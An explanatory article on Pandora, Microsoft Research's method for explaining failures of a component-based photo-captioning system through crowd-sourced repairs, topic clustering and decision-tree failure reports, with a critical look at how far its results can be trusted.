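# Pandora: Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz's method for explaining AI system failures, and Microsoft's Error Analysis tool

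## The problem, the captioning system and the first repairs by hand

Pandora is a set of methods for finding out when and how an AI system fails. It applies to component-based systems, in which separately trained parts pass their outputs to one another. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz introduced it at Microsoft Research in *Towards Accountable AI* (2018) and tried it on a photo-captioning system. The method combines people's judgments with signals from inside the running system. It summarises failures as decision trees, which sort cases using readable yes-or-no questions. Microsoft's Error Analysis tool, released in 2021, took up part of the approach.

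Besmira Nushi spent more than seven years at Microsoft Research and now manages AI research at NVIDIA in Zurich. Ece Kamar led Microsoft's AI Frontiers lab before becoming chief technology officer of the company Turing. Turing (2026) announced the appointment on 1 September, and the lab became part of Microsoft AI the same month, according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page. Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer.

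### What one accuracy figure hides

Developers usually report a machine-learned system's performance on a test set as a single number, such as its accuracy or false positive rate. These numbers are useful for comparing systems, but they don't show where the errors fall. Nushi and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnostic system that is 95% accurate but makes most of its errors on the symptoms of one under-represented group. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 patients, 100 of them from that group, the system might make 40 of its 50 mistakes on the group. It would then be wrong for 40% of the group and about 1% of everyone else. A doctor who knew this, and not just the overall accuracy, could rely on the system for most patients and double-check its results for the group.

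Even a complete list of a component-based system's failures doesn't show which component caused them, so a developer still wouldn't know which one to improve. Nushi and Kamar studied this problem before they built Pandora, and they used the same captioning system for both projects.

### From photograph to caption

Hao Fang and colleagues described the captioning system in 2015, and it was among the winners of that year's captioning challenge. It became a blueprint for several applications, including descriptions of images for visually impaired people. Its developers trained each of its three components separately on MSCOCO, a collection of 160,000 images with five human-written captions each.

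The Visual Detector takes an image and produces a list of words, each with a recognition score. For a photograph of a snowboarder in mid-air, the list begins with "snowboard" at 0.96, "snow" at 0.94, "man" at 0.89, "mountain" at 0.87 and "skis" at 0.71. The Detector can only produce words that are among the 1,000 most common in the training captions.

The word list then goes to the Language Model, a statistical model of which word sequences are likely. It assembles candidate captions from the detected words and forwards the 500 most likely, each with a log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. Values nearer zero mean a more likely sentence. "A man riding skis on a snowy mountain" gets −5.62, and "A man flying through the air on a snowboard" gets −9.51. If the logarithms are natural ones, the model treats the skiing sentence as roughly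 49 times as probable. Because the model has no access to the image, this difference reflects only which wording is more likely in English captions in general.

The Caption Reranker brings the image back in. It scores each candidate on several features, among them the similarity between a vector that represents the image and a vector that represents the caption, the log-likelihood from the Language Model, and the length of the sentence. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the system's output. Here the snowboard caption comes first, with a score of −4.48. (This score mixes several features, so it is not comparable with the −9.51 that the same sentence got one step earlier.)

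So the final caption is good even though the Detector listed skis and the Language Model ranked the skiing sentence higher, because the last component made up for the weaknesses of the other two. Much of the difficulty in diagnosing such a system comes from this kind of compensation.

### Why blame is hard to assign

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) argue that failures in a system of learned components can't be diagnosed simply by finding the broken part, as they can in a machine whose parts either work or do not. One reason is that the quality of learned components is a matter of degree. If every component is partly right on nearly every input, there may be no broken part to find. For example, a word list can have the right animal at the top and several irrelevant words below it, and a caption can be accurate but lack detail, or be detailed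 but slightly wrong.

The components are also entangled, meaning that the quality of one depends on the output of another. One photograph in the 2017 study shows a teddy bear and a cake, but no blender, and the system captioned it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The Detector had ranked "blender" fifteenth in its word list, with a score of 0.57, well below "teddy" at 0.92 and "cake" at 0.90. The Language Model then used the word in a sentence with little common sense, which it ranked 108th among its candidates. The Reranker moved that sentence to first place, above "A teddy bear in front of a birthday cake". The components' modest mistakes had combined to produce an absurd caption, and Nushi and colleagues conclude that in a case like this one cannot separate each component's contribution to the error.

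Correcting an upstream component's output can make the final output worse. The study's term for this is non-monotonic error. Its example is another teddy bear, this one wearing glasses and sitting on a keyboard. The Detector's list wrongly included "computer" at 0.91 and had "glasses" at only 0.63. The resulting caption was nearly right: "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". With a corrected list, containing just "teddy", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", all at a score of 1.0, the system produced a caption about a person "wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear". The Language Model assigns a low probability to bears in glasses, so it added a person to wear them. The original list had apparently given the glasses so little weight that the model could leave them out, which hid this limitation until the list was corrected.

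Developers often tune later components to suppress the errors of earlier ones, so when they improve an earlier component, the tuning no longer matches its errors.

### Correcting one component at a time

If inspecting a system cannot show which component is to blame, one alternative is to test an improved system. Building a better component for every test would be slow and expensive, so Nushi, Kamar, Horvitz and their co-author Donald Kossmann had people simulate the improvements. They used crowd workers, who are paid to complete small tasks online, and hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Nushi and colleagues later called the approach counterfactual analysis because it measures what the system would have done if one part had been better.

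The procedure has four steps. Workers first rate the captions that the unmodified system produces. In separate tasks, workers then correct the output of a single component. The researchers replace the original output with the corrected version and run the remaining components as usual. Workers then rate the new captions. When a test covers several components, the researchers alternate corrections and reruns down the pipeline, so that workers correcting a later component see inputs that result from the earlier corrections.

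For the captioning system the researchers designed five kinds of repair, in consultation with the system's designers:

- For the Visual Detector, workers looked at the image and added or removed objects (nouns) in the word list.
- A separate task did the same for activities (verbs).
- For the Language Model, workers marked captions that described situations unlikely in the real world, such as a cat playing a video game.
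- Workers also graded the fluency of captions and highlighted the faulty phrases.
- For the Caption Reranker, workers saw the image with the Reranker's top ten captions in random order and picked up to three that fitted best.

Workers did not see the image in the two Language Model tasks, because the Language Model has no access to it either. A repair should simulate a better version of the existing component, and a worker who could see the image would be simulating a different architecture. Captions that the workers rejected were left out of the list sent to the Reranker.

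Nushi and colleagues used 1,000 images drawn at random from the MSCOCO validation set. Workers rated each caption from 1 to 5 for accuracy, detail and language, gave a yes or no for common sense, and added a general score from 1 to 5. The researchers gave no instructions for the general score, to avoid influencing which quality workers would care about most. A caption counted as satisfactory if a majority of its raters gave it a general score of 4 or 5.

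Some crowd workers are careless, and there is often no answer key to check their work against. The researchers trained workers with examples and feedback, and released the tasks in small batches (of 250 image-caption pairs, for instance) to prevent fatigue and bad habits. They flagged cases where workers disagreed, but because some of the judgments are subjective, they reviewed each flagged case before rejecting anyone's work.

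### What the repairs changed

Before any repair, 57.8% of the 1,000 images had a satisfactory caption. The table gives the share after each repair, and the gain both in percentage points and relative to the initial 57.8%. The headline gains that Nushi and colleagues report, 18%, 3%, 27% and 50%, are all relative.

| Repair | Satisfactory captions | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
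| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 | +20% |
| Visual Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 | −1% |
| Visual Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 | +18% |
| Language Model | 59.3% | +1.5 | +3% |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 | +27% |
| All components | 86.9% | +29.1 | +50% |

Correcting the activities in the Detector's output backfired. With only the objects corrected, 69.1% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting the activities as well improved the word lists further but lowered the share to 68.0%. Correcting only the activities left the system slightly worse than making no corrections. The study's explanation is that the Language Model often cannot build a sensible sentence around the right verb, and produces captions like "A woman holding an office".

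These drops are small, and the tables give no margins of error. A drop of 1.1 points is a net loss of eleven captions in a thousand. But two other measures also fell with activity corrections. The average language score fell from 4.51 to 4.43, though it did not change with object corrections. CIDEr, an automatic score that compares a caption with human-written ones, fell from 0.974 to 0.948 with activity corrections alone. The effect is probably real, but across the whole system the corrections were mostly wasted effort, and dramatic reversals like the bear in glasses are individual cases.

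The object lists had more room for improvement than the activity lists. Precision, the share of listed words that belong there, was 0.44 for objects and 0.80 for activities. More than half of the words on a typical object list were wrong or irrelevant, and the workers' corrections cut the average list from 12.2 words to 5.7. Missing words were much rarer. Removing words without adding any raised the share of satisfactory captions to 66.8%, while adding words without removing any brought it to only 58.5%. A developer improving the Detector would learn from this to make it more selective.

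The Language Model repairs barely improved the overall result, although they removed a quarter of the captions that the system had originally ranked first. The ratings suggest that the main problem was accuracy, which averaged 2.58 out of 5 for unsatisfactory captions and 4.47 for satisfactory ones. Even the unsatisfactory captions averaged 4.26 for language, and about 90% of them passed the common-sense question. Most captions with a language fault had other faults too, and removing a badly worded caption did not ensure that its replacement was accurate.

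Fixing the Reranker improved the system most. The system's designers had expected improvements to the Visual Detector to matter more, and this is the clearest case in the study of the method contradicting an informed guess. When workers chose among the top ten captions, the winning caption changed for 76.9% of the images, and in 46.1% of cases no worker picked the system's original choice. The list often contained good captions that the Reranker had failed to select. A common error, as in the blender example, was to favour a sentence containing a word that the Detector had scored low. Nushi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the similarity between image and caption.

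Reranking alone, however, could produce a good caption for at most 80.8% of the images, because for the other 19.2% most workers found no good caption in the top ten. The complete set of repairs reached 86.9%, which was possible because repairs earlier in the pipeline change the ten captions available. The gains from repairing each of the three components alone add up to 27.5 percentage points, while repairing all three together gained 29.1. The difference is consistent with entanglement, where one repair has its full effect only once another is in place, but 1.6 points is weak evidence by itself.

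The ranking of components calls for caution because each repair simulates a component that performs as well as a small group of people. The Reranker's repair also closely resembles the final test, since one set of workers picks the caption they like best and another set grades it. A large gain there is therefore not surprising. The ranking measures how much each component limits the system, but not how hard it would be to build the better version. Nushi and colleagues acknowledge that flawless components are often not achievable and propose testing imperfect ones by applying only some of the corrections, but all their own figures come from the full corrections.

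After all the repairs, 13.1% of the images still lacked a satisfactory caption. In one case the right word was "guitar", which is not in the system's vocabulary, so correcting the word list did not help. In another, "horse" was on the list both before and after the correction, but the scene was so unusual that no candidate sentence described it. Repairs that keep the existing architecture cannot fix problems like these.

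The most expensive run, with all the repairs and a round of ratings, cost $1,850, or $1.85 per image. Repairs to the Language Model cost $900, those to the Visual Detector $450 and those to the Reranker $250, and the ratings cost another $250. Workers earned between one and five cents per task. The Language Model repairs took almost half the money and achieved the least, but their cost falls with use because the system repeats sentences, and one that workers have rejected can be removed wherever it recurs. The rejections collected on the 1,000 images also removed 16.1% of the first-choice captions across the full validation set of 40,504 images.

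The approach needs components with clearly defined inputs and outputs that people can understand and correct, and it cannot handle systems whose components feed back into one another. Nushi and colleagues concluded, without testing it, that it would suit a question-answering system and an email reminder service, but ran it only on the captioning system. It helps developers decide what to fix next, but does not show which inputs the system handles badly, which was the question in the diagnostic example. To address that question, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz reused the workers' corrections a year later as data for Pandora.

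## Building the failure reports

In the 2017 repair study, the researchers put the workers' corrections back into the captioning system and reran it. For Pandora, Nushi and colleagues used the same corrections only to measure how good each original output was, by comparing it with the corrected version. They then trained decision trees to predict, from that quality or from the content of the image, whether the final caption succeeded.

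### Conditions for using the method

As in the repair study, the system must have separable components with inputs and outputs that people can understand. For example, a component could output a list of words, but not a vector of unlabelled numbers, which nobody could look at and correct. Nushi and colleagues suggested in 2017 that if a system's code has no clean modules, a designer may still be able to divide it at points where data reliably pass and people can examine the data.

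The designer also chooses a sample of inputs to analyse. Training data are suitable for explaining the system's current behaviour, and unseen test data for debugging its errors on new inputs. For the captioning system, the researchers reused the 1,000 validation images from the repair study.

### Step 1: collect judgments from people

Every report requires a label for each image, marking whether the system succeeded or failed. Workers see the image with its caption and judge whether the caption would satisfactorily describe it to a visually impaired user. The majority verdict becomes the label that the decision trees are built to predict.

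The word lists that workers corrected for the repair study are used to identify what is in each image. A majority vote settles any disagreement between workers. The workers were told to keep only words worth mentioning in a caption, so a list might leave out a clock that is visible on a kitchen wall. Each word then becomes a yes-or-no feature of the image.

The corrections also measure the quality of the Detector. Suppose it lists "snowboard", "snow", "man", "mountain" and "skis" for a photograph, and workers remove "skis" and add "helmet" and "sky". Four of the Detector's five words were right, so its precision is 4/5, or 0.80. It found four of the six words on the corrected list, so its recall is 4/6, or 0.67.

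The measure for the Language Model is how many of its sentences workers flagged as badly worded or lacking common sense. In 2017 workers checked only sentences that had reached the Reranker's top ten, so the measure covers a small and favourable selection of the 500 candidates. The features for the Caption Reranker record whether workers picked its first choice and whether they found any satisfactory caption in the top ten.

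The researchers trained and screened workers as in the repair study. Three workers made each correction to the Detector's and Language Model's output, while five rated each caption and five chose among the Reranker's top ten. Screening matters because two careless workers out of three can decide a majority vote.

### Why the labels come from people

Automatic caption scores would have been cheaper, but they compare a caption with human-written reference captions without using the image. BLEU counts shared word sequences, METEOR also accepts word stems and synonyms, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases. A good caption can score badly on these measures because it uses different words from the references.

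Nushi and colleagues relied on *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016), which compared such scores with human ratings of individual captions. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. On the Flickr 8K photo collection, BLEU-4 scored 0.14, METEOR 0.42 and CIDEr 0.44, while agreement between human raters was 0.73. Agreement on individual captions matters because Pandora uses a verdict on every image. A score that ranks whole systems correctly could still mislabel many of the 1,000 images.

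Better automatic scores are now available to anyone repeating the procedure. In *RIGEL*, Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a multimodal language model on human judgments and reached about 0.60 on the Flickr 8K expert ratings, where CIDEr again got 0.44. That might be good enough for part of the labelling, though still well below the agreement between people.

The older scores have become less suitable as captions have grown longer. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, tested the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO images. Its CIDEr score was 69.6 when its captions averaged 14.5 words and 0.3 when they averaged 49.5. Human captions scored 87.6. The drop is mostly due to the mismatch between the longer captions and the short reference captions, since scores that use the image fell far less or rose.

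### Step 2: choose a view

A view is a set of features that the report relates to failure. A content view uses the content of the input to describe when the system fails, and a component view uses the state of the components to describe how it fails. Either can use crowd data, which show what an ideal system should know, or system data, which are available inside the running system, so there are four views in all.

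| View | Question | Features for the captioning system |
|---|---|---|
| Content, crowd data | Which kinds of image does the system handle badly? | Objects and activities on the corrected list, and the number of each |
| Content, system data | Which detections tend to accompany failure? | Objects and activities on the Detector's own list, and the number of each |
| Component, crowd data | Which component errors tend to accompany failure? | Detector precision and recall, for objects and activities separately; language and common sense of the Language Model's sentences; satisfaction with the Reranker's top ten |
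| Component, system data | Which confidence scores tend to accompany failure? | Average, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of each component's scores; the Detector's and Language Model's scores for the final caption |

The crowd-data content view is the most useful for telling customers and users what to expect. Only the system-data views could predict a failure while the system is running, because nobody will have corrected the word list for a new photograph. These views still need human satisfaction labels for training.

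The views also differ in cost. The system-data views need only the satisfaction labels, which cost $250 for 1,000 images at 2017 prices. The crowd-data content view also needs corrected word lists, which bring the total to $700, and the crowd-data component view needs all the repair tasks.

In the component view built from crowd data, satisfaction with the Reranker's top ten captions includes opinions of the final caption, so it partly measures the outcome that the tree is supposed to predict.

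The example below fills in part of the system-data component view for the photograph of the snowboarder. The Detector's values are only illustrative, because its real list is longer than the five scores that Nushi and colleagues show.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Detector, average of 0.96, 0.94, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.71 | 0.874 |
| Detector, standard deviation | 0.088 |
| Detector, maximum | 0.96 |
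| Detector, minimum | 0.71 |
| Language Model, maximum log-likelihood | −5.62 |
| Language Model, log-likelihood of the final caption | −9.51 |
| Reranker, maximum (its score for the final caption) | −4.48 |

Another group of features summarises the Detector's scores for the words in the final caption, "A man flying through the air on a snowboard". The scores for "man" (0.89) and "snowboard" (0.96) are known, but the calculation would also need those for "flying" and "air". These features can show when a caption relies on a doubtful detection, which an average over the whole word list could hide.

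### Step 3: cluster the images

A system may fail for different reasons on images of kitchens and images of tennis matches, so Pandora groups the images by topic and analyses each group separately. To form the groups, it treats each image as a document whose words are the objects listed for it. The lists can come from workers, in which case a baseball cluster contains images that show baseball, or from the Detector, in which case it contains images where the Detector reported baseball, correctly or not.

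To group the images, Nushi and colleagues measured how far apart they were using Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. If each possible word is one dimension, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the distance between two images is the square root of the number of words that appear in only one of their lists. "Snow, man, snowboard" and "snow, man, skis" differ on two words, so their distance is √2, or about 1.41. "Snow, man, snowboard" and "stove, sink, counter" differ on six, so their distance is √6, or about 2.45.

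With this coding, short lists can look more similar than they are. An image listing only "dog" and another listing only "pizza" are also 1.41 apart, although they share no words. Nushi and colleagues accept that other clustering algorithms may be suitable, and a designer with many short lists might want a distance that accounts for shared words.

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. Once clusters contain several images, the algorithm needs a linkage rule that defines the distance between clusters, such as the average distance over all pairs of images. The 2018 study does not specify a linkage rule. Different rules can produce different clusters from the same lists, so anyone repeating the work has to choose one.

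The sequence of merges forms a tree, and cutting it at a chosen level gives the clusters. Nushi and colleagues used 30 clusters, with an average of 33 images each. In the tree they built from crowd data, snowboarding and skiing were separate clusters under the same parent. A designer who wants one report on both can merge them at that parent without changing the other clusters. With an algorithm that produces only a flat set of clusters, reducing the number could rearrange all of them.

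### Step 4: produce the reports

The simplest report gives the satisfaction rate, which is the share of images with a satisfactory caption, for the whole sample and for each cluster. The other two reports are decision trees and feature rankings, which a designer can produce for a generic model trained on all images or for one cluster at a time.

To build a tree, the training algorithm finds the question that best separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory captions, divides the images by their answers, and repeats the process within each branch. The final groups, or leaves, show how many images of each kind they contain, and a designer can open a leaf to see its images. Nushi and colleagues give an example of a rule that a branch might express: if the Detector's precision is below 0.8 and the Reranker has fewer than five satisfactory captions, the system fails in 95% of cases. They do not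 report the maximum depth of the trees, so anyone repeating the work would also have to choose that.

The criterion for choosing questions is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature X and an outcome Y, it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_x\sum_y p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here p(x,y) is the share of images with a particular combination of feature and outcome, and p(x)p(y) is the share expected if the two were unrelated. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

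Suppose 58 of 100 images have satisfactory captions. The Detector reports a certain word in 20 of the images, and only 6 of those have satisfactory captions. Of the other 80 images, 52 do.

| Case | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word detected, caption satisfactory | 0.06 | 0.116 | −0.0571 |
| Word detected, caption unsatisfactory | 0.14 | 0.084 | +0.1032 |
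| Word not detected, caption satisfactory | 0.52 | 0.464 | +0.0855 |
| Word not detected, caption unsatisfactory | 0.28 | 0.336 | −0.0736 |

The contributions add up to about 0.058 bits. The uncertainty about success is 0.981 bits before anyone checks for the word, so this feature removes about 6% of it. The reduction is small, even though the word lowers the success rate from 65% to 30%, because the word appears in only a fifth of the images.

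Mutual information can also detect relationships that correlation misses. If captions failed for images with very few objects and for images with very many, the correlation between the number of objects and success could be close to zero even though the mutual information was high. But mutual information has no sign, so the designer has to look at the success rates to learn whether a word with a high value is associated with success or failure.

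The feature ranking lists a view's features by their mutual information with human satisfaction. It is needed because the tree tends to leave out features that are correlated with those it has already used. Suppose a second word appears in exactly the same 20 images as the first. Its mutual information with satisfaction is also 0.058 bits, but once the tree has split on the first word, the second is present in every image on one side and absent from every image on the other. Splitting on the second word would add no information, so the tree omits it, and a designer who read only the tree might conclude that it didn't matter. The ranking would show both words. A designer can also remove the first word and retrain the tree to see which conditions replace it.

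The ranking scores each feature separately, so unlike a tree, it cannot show that two conditions matter only in combination.

Nushi and colleagues include an image's cluster as a feature in their published rankings for the generic model. Their content rankings include both an object cluster and an activity cluster, although the clustering procedure they describe uses only objects. Anyone repeating the method faithfully would therefore need to add cluster membership to the features in the table of views.

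### Adapting the procedure to another system

Nushi and colleagues describe how they would apply Pandora to a hypothetical assistant that recognises a user's face, listens to a single request and responds. The assistant has a face recogniser, a speech recogniser and a dialogue manager. It meets the conditions because people can check whether an image contains a face, transcribe the speech, understand what each component produces and judge the response.

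The designer would have to replace all the crowd tasks. Workers would label the images and transcribe the recordings to establish the true content, correct the output of each of the three components, and rate their satisfaction with the response. The new corrections would provide new features. For example, the share of words that the speech recogniser got wrong could replace the Detector's precision and recall. The designer might also add signals from inside the assistant.

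The analysis would stay the same, but the clustering would need a new basis because a recording has no list of visible objects. One option would be the words of the transcribed request, which would group the assistant's failures by what users asked for.

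## Reading the reports and judging how far to trust them

For the 2018 case study, Nushi and colleagues divided the 1,000 images into 30 clusters. They published results for ten clusters built from workers' word lists (crowd data) and ten built from the Visual Detector's lists (system data).

### Which kinds of image failed

In the ten crowd-data clusters, the share of satisfactory captions ranged from 45.5%, for men with phones, ties and hats, to 100%, for vegetables. It was 60.4% for waterfronts and 75.0% for snowboarding. Nine of the ten clusters were above the 57.8% for all images. Unless the cluster of men was very large, the 20 unpublished clusters must have done worse on average, and a designer looking for failures would have wanted to see them.

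Six topics appear in both sets of clusters.

| Topic | Satisfactory captions, clusters from workers' lists | Satisfactory captions, clusters from the Detector's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 80.0% | 62.8% |
| Kitchen | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| Tennis | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Vegetables | 100% | 88.9% |
| Trains | 77.4% | 61.3% |
| Desk | 72.4% | 55.6% |

The system did well on images that really showed baseball, but less well on those where the Detector reported it. Nushi and colleagues took this to suggest that the Detector finds most real baseball scenes but also reports baseball where there is none. One pair of clusters is weak evidence, since the gap amounts to about six captions if each cluster had the average 33 images. But the Detector's cluster did worse for five of the six topics, as one would expect if false detections were common.

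The evidence on cats is stronger. The Detector reported a cat in 20% of the images, but only 3.8% contained one. Even if it found every real cat, at least four-fifths of its cat reports were false. In the generic content ranking for system data, "cat" was the second most informative feature, behind the image's object cluster, but it was not in the top ten for crowd data. So the Detector's report of a cat was the useful warning sign, whether or not the photograph contained one. The system-data cluster whose most common words were "dog", "cat", "man", "bear" and "bed" had the lowest satisfaction rate of the 20 published clusters, at 32.1%.

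The most informative features also changed with the topic. In the crowd data, the top ten for tennis included "grass", "net" and "swinging", while the top ten for all images included "vegetables", "riding" and "zoo". Only the number of objects and the activity cluster appeared in both lists.

### Reading the trees

One branch of the crowd-data tree for kitchens amounts to the rule that the caption will probably fail if someone in the kitchen is standing. To find out why, the researchers looked at the images in that branch's leaf and compared the system's captions with human ones. They concluded that "standing" is too generic and people prefer captions with a more specific activity, such as cooking or preparing food.

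That explanation is plausible, but it came from the researchers' reading of the images, not from the tree. "Standing" may simply pick out the kitchens with a person in them, which could be harder to caption whatever the person is doing. A designer could check this by looking at kitchen images where the person is sitting.

The system-data tree for baseball has a stranger rule. If the Detector reports a kite in an image from this cluster, the caption is usually wrong. If it reports no kite and fewer than 12 objects, the system does very well.

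A third tree, trained on the confidence scores for all images, links failure to captions whose words got Detector scores of 0.92 or less. The blender caption from the repair study fits this pattern. None of the five most informative features in this view came from the Language Model or the Caption Reranker, even though the system picks the final caption by its Reranker score.

### How well the trees predicted failure

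The researchers measured how often a tree's prediction matched the workers' majority verdict. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the images into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until they had tested on each part.

| View | One generic tree | A separate tree per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Content, crowd data | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| Component, crowd data | 71.1% | 74.7% |
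| Content, system data | 62.8% | 78.6% |
| Component, system data | 67.8% | 78.0% |

Separate trees were more accurate in every view. The content views gained most, about 16 points each, probably because rules about content don't carry over well between topics. For example, a net matters in a tennis photograph but hardly anywhere else, while a poor word list is bad for any caption.

Nushi and colleagues report that individual workers agreed with the majority verdict 84.1% of the time. The trees can score higher than this because they predict the majority's verdict, not one person's. The snowboarding content tree reached 95.0%, against 86.3% agreement among workers. Each worker's vote also counts towards the majority, which raises the agreement figure. Five workers tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.

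### Comparison with guessing

The 2018 study does not compare the trees with simple guessing, but its published figures allow a rough comparison. Always answering "satisfactory" would be right for 57.8% of the images. The generic content trees beat that by 5 percentage points on system data but only 2 on crowd data. The generic component trees beat it by 10 points on system data and 13 on crowd data.

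A fairer baseline for the separate trees is to always guess the more common outcome in the image's cluster. Guessing "satisfactory" for baseball would be right 80% of the time, and guessing "unsatisfactory" for the men with phones would be right 54.5% of the time.

| Average over the ten published clusters | Guessing the commoner outcome | Content trees | Component trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd data | 71% | 81% | 80% |
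| System data | 69% | 83% | 85% |

So the trees learned something beyond the cluster's success rate, which raised their scores by about 10 points on crowd data and 14 to 16 on system data. The gains were uneven. The vegetables trees scored 100%, but guessing would have too, because every caption in that cluster was satisfactory. The crowd-data content tree for trains scored 77.5%, compared with 77.4% for guessing. The component tree for the men with phones scored 84.2%, nearly 30 points above guessing.

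Part of the improvement from generic to separate trees therefore comes from the clustering alone. Guessing by cluster beats a single guess for all images if at least one cluster fails more often than it succeeds, and at least one does. The ten published success rates are not enough to calculate the size of this effect across all 30 clusters. The published clusters were also easier than average for the trees, whose crowd-data content accuracy was 81% on those clusters and 75.6% overall.

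The same issue arises in current work on language models, where a predictor of failure can look good mainly because it detects which inputs are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activations predict that its answer will be correct. Early in the model's reasoning, the activations added little across questions once the comparison accounted for each question's difficulty, although they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

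In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), including Kamar and Horvitz, reasonably argue that accuracy is not enough to judge a tree meant to describe failures. Suppose a system fails on 200 of 1,000 images, and a tree separates 220 images with 100 failures from 780 images with the other 100. Success is more common in both groups, so the tree always predicts success and is no more accurate than having no tree and assuming success every time. But it has found a group of images on which the system fails 45% of the time, against 13% for the rest, which a designer would want to know.

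Singla and colleagues instead score a tree by the average failure rate of its leaves, weighting each leaf by its share of all failures. In the example each leaf contains half the failures, so the score is 0.5 × 45.5% + 0.5 × 12.8%, or about 29%, compared with an overall failure rate of 20%. The 2018 study doesn't report this score, so the generic content tree may be more informative than its two-point gain suggests. Accuracy still matters for a tree meant to predict failures while the system is running.

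### Can the system's own signals replace people's corrections?

Nushi and colleagues concluded that views trained on system data are at least as accurate as views trained on crowd data, which they saw as promising for predicting failures in real time. Views trained on system data were more accurate in three of the four comparisons, each time by about three points. In the fourth, the generic component view, crowd data reached 71.1% and system data 67.8%. The study gives no margins of error, and with 1,000 images, differences of three points could be due to chance, so it would be safer to conclude that the two are about equally accurate.

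The exception may come from one feature, workers' satisfaction with the Reranker's ten best captions, which ranks first in the crowd-data component ranking and partly measures the outcome itself. In the repair study, most workers found none of the ten good for 192 of the 1,000 images. If all the workers had judged consistently, predicting failure for those images and success for the rest would have been right 77% of the time, more often than the whole generic tree.

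The tree's lower score suggests that the two sets of judgments were not fully consistent, or that the tree learned some chance patterns. The feature is still useful for diagnosis because it separates failures that better reranking of the ten captions could fix from failures that reranking could not fix. But it is poor evidence that a component's quality predicts failure, and the study does not report the accuracy without the feature.

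For real-time use, overall accuracy is also not enough, because it doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms. A 78% accurate tree might miss few failures and raise many false alarms, or the reverse, and the difference would matter a great deal to a visually impaired user.

The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, and confidence scores can become less useful for predicting errors when conditions change. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL's internal confidence was a useful signal of error when images were mildly or moderately degraded. But in severe low light, the model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22 while its internal confidence fell by only 0.057. A designer would have to retest a rule like the 0.92 threshold on the photographs that users take.

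### Small clusters and chance patterns

With 33 images in an average cluster, each round of cross-validation trains a tree on about 26 images and tests it on six or seven. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) found errors of around 10 percentage points in either direction for accuracies measured on 100 samples. Even under ideal conditions the error was 7 points, and the same ideal-case calculation gives about 12 points for 33 samples. The accuracy for a single cluster is therefore very uncertain, but the averages over all 30 clusters use all 1,000 images and are much more reliable, so the 16-point advantage of separate content trees is unlikely to be due to chance.

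Individual rules are more vulnerable to chance. The kitchen cluster's 58.6% would fit 17 satisfactory captions out of 29. Suppose 50 words each appear in three of those 29 images and are unrelated to whether the caption is satisfactory. On average, three of the 50 would still appear only in images with failed captions, so each would seem to predict failure perfectly.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced the Slice Finder tool, includes statistical controls for such false discoveries, but the Pandora study describes none. *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using trees* (2023) lists statistical rigour as one of the differences between its method and earlier tree-based work, including Pandora.

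Cross-validation partly guards against rules that arose by chance, because such rules should not predict failures on new images. But each round trains a new tree, so the reported accuracy describes the training procedure rather than the particular rules about standing and kites.

Those rules might also change with slightly different data. According to *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023), this commonly happens when many different models predict about equally well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) treats having many such models as a strength, since an expert can pick the most interpretable of several equally accurate trees. That works for prediction but helps less with debugging, where two equally accurate trees may suggest different repairs. Nushi and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are not unique.

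The choice of clusters also matters. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, call Pandora effective at finding features that correlate with or predict failure, but note that it depends on the clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups. The generic tree is a fallback, though it was the weakest predictor for content.

More images would help with most of these problems. Singla and colleagues analysed ImageNet's training images because there were 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. Even 50 is more than Pandora's average cluster. For the system-data views, satisfaction labels for 10,000 images would have cost only about $2,500 at 2017 prices and raised the average cluster to 333 images.

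### From association to repair

A condition that accompanies failure may not cause it, so removing the condition may not help. After reading the kitchen tree, a designer might decide to train the Detector to recognize more specific activities. The 2017 experiment by Nushi and colleagues suggests that this could be wasted work, since correcting only the activities did not improve the captions overall.

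The two studies agree in another case. The component ranking from the crowd data puts the Detector's precision for objects above its recall, and in the repair experiment, removing wrong words helped far more than adding missing ones. Pandora is probably best used to suggest repairs, which the designer can then simulate before building anything.

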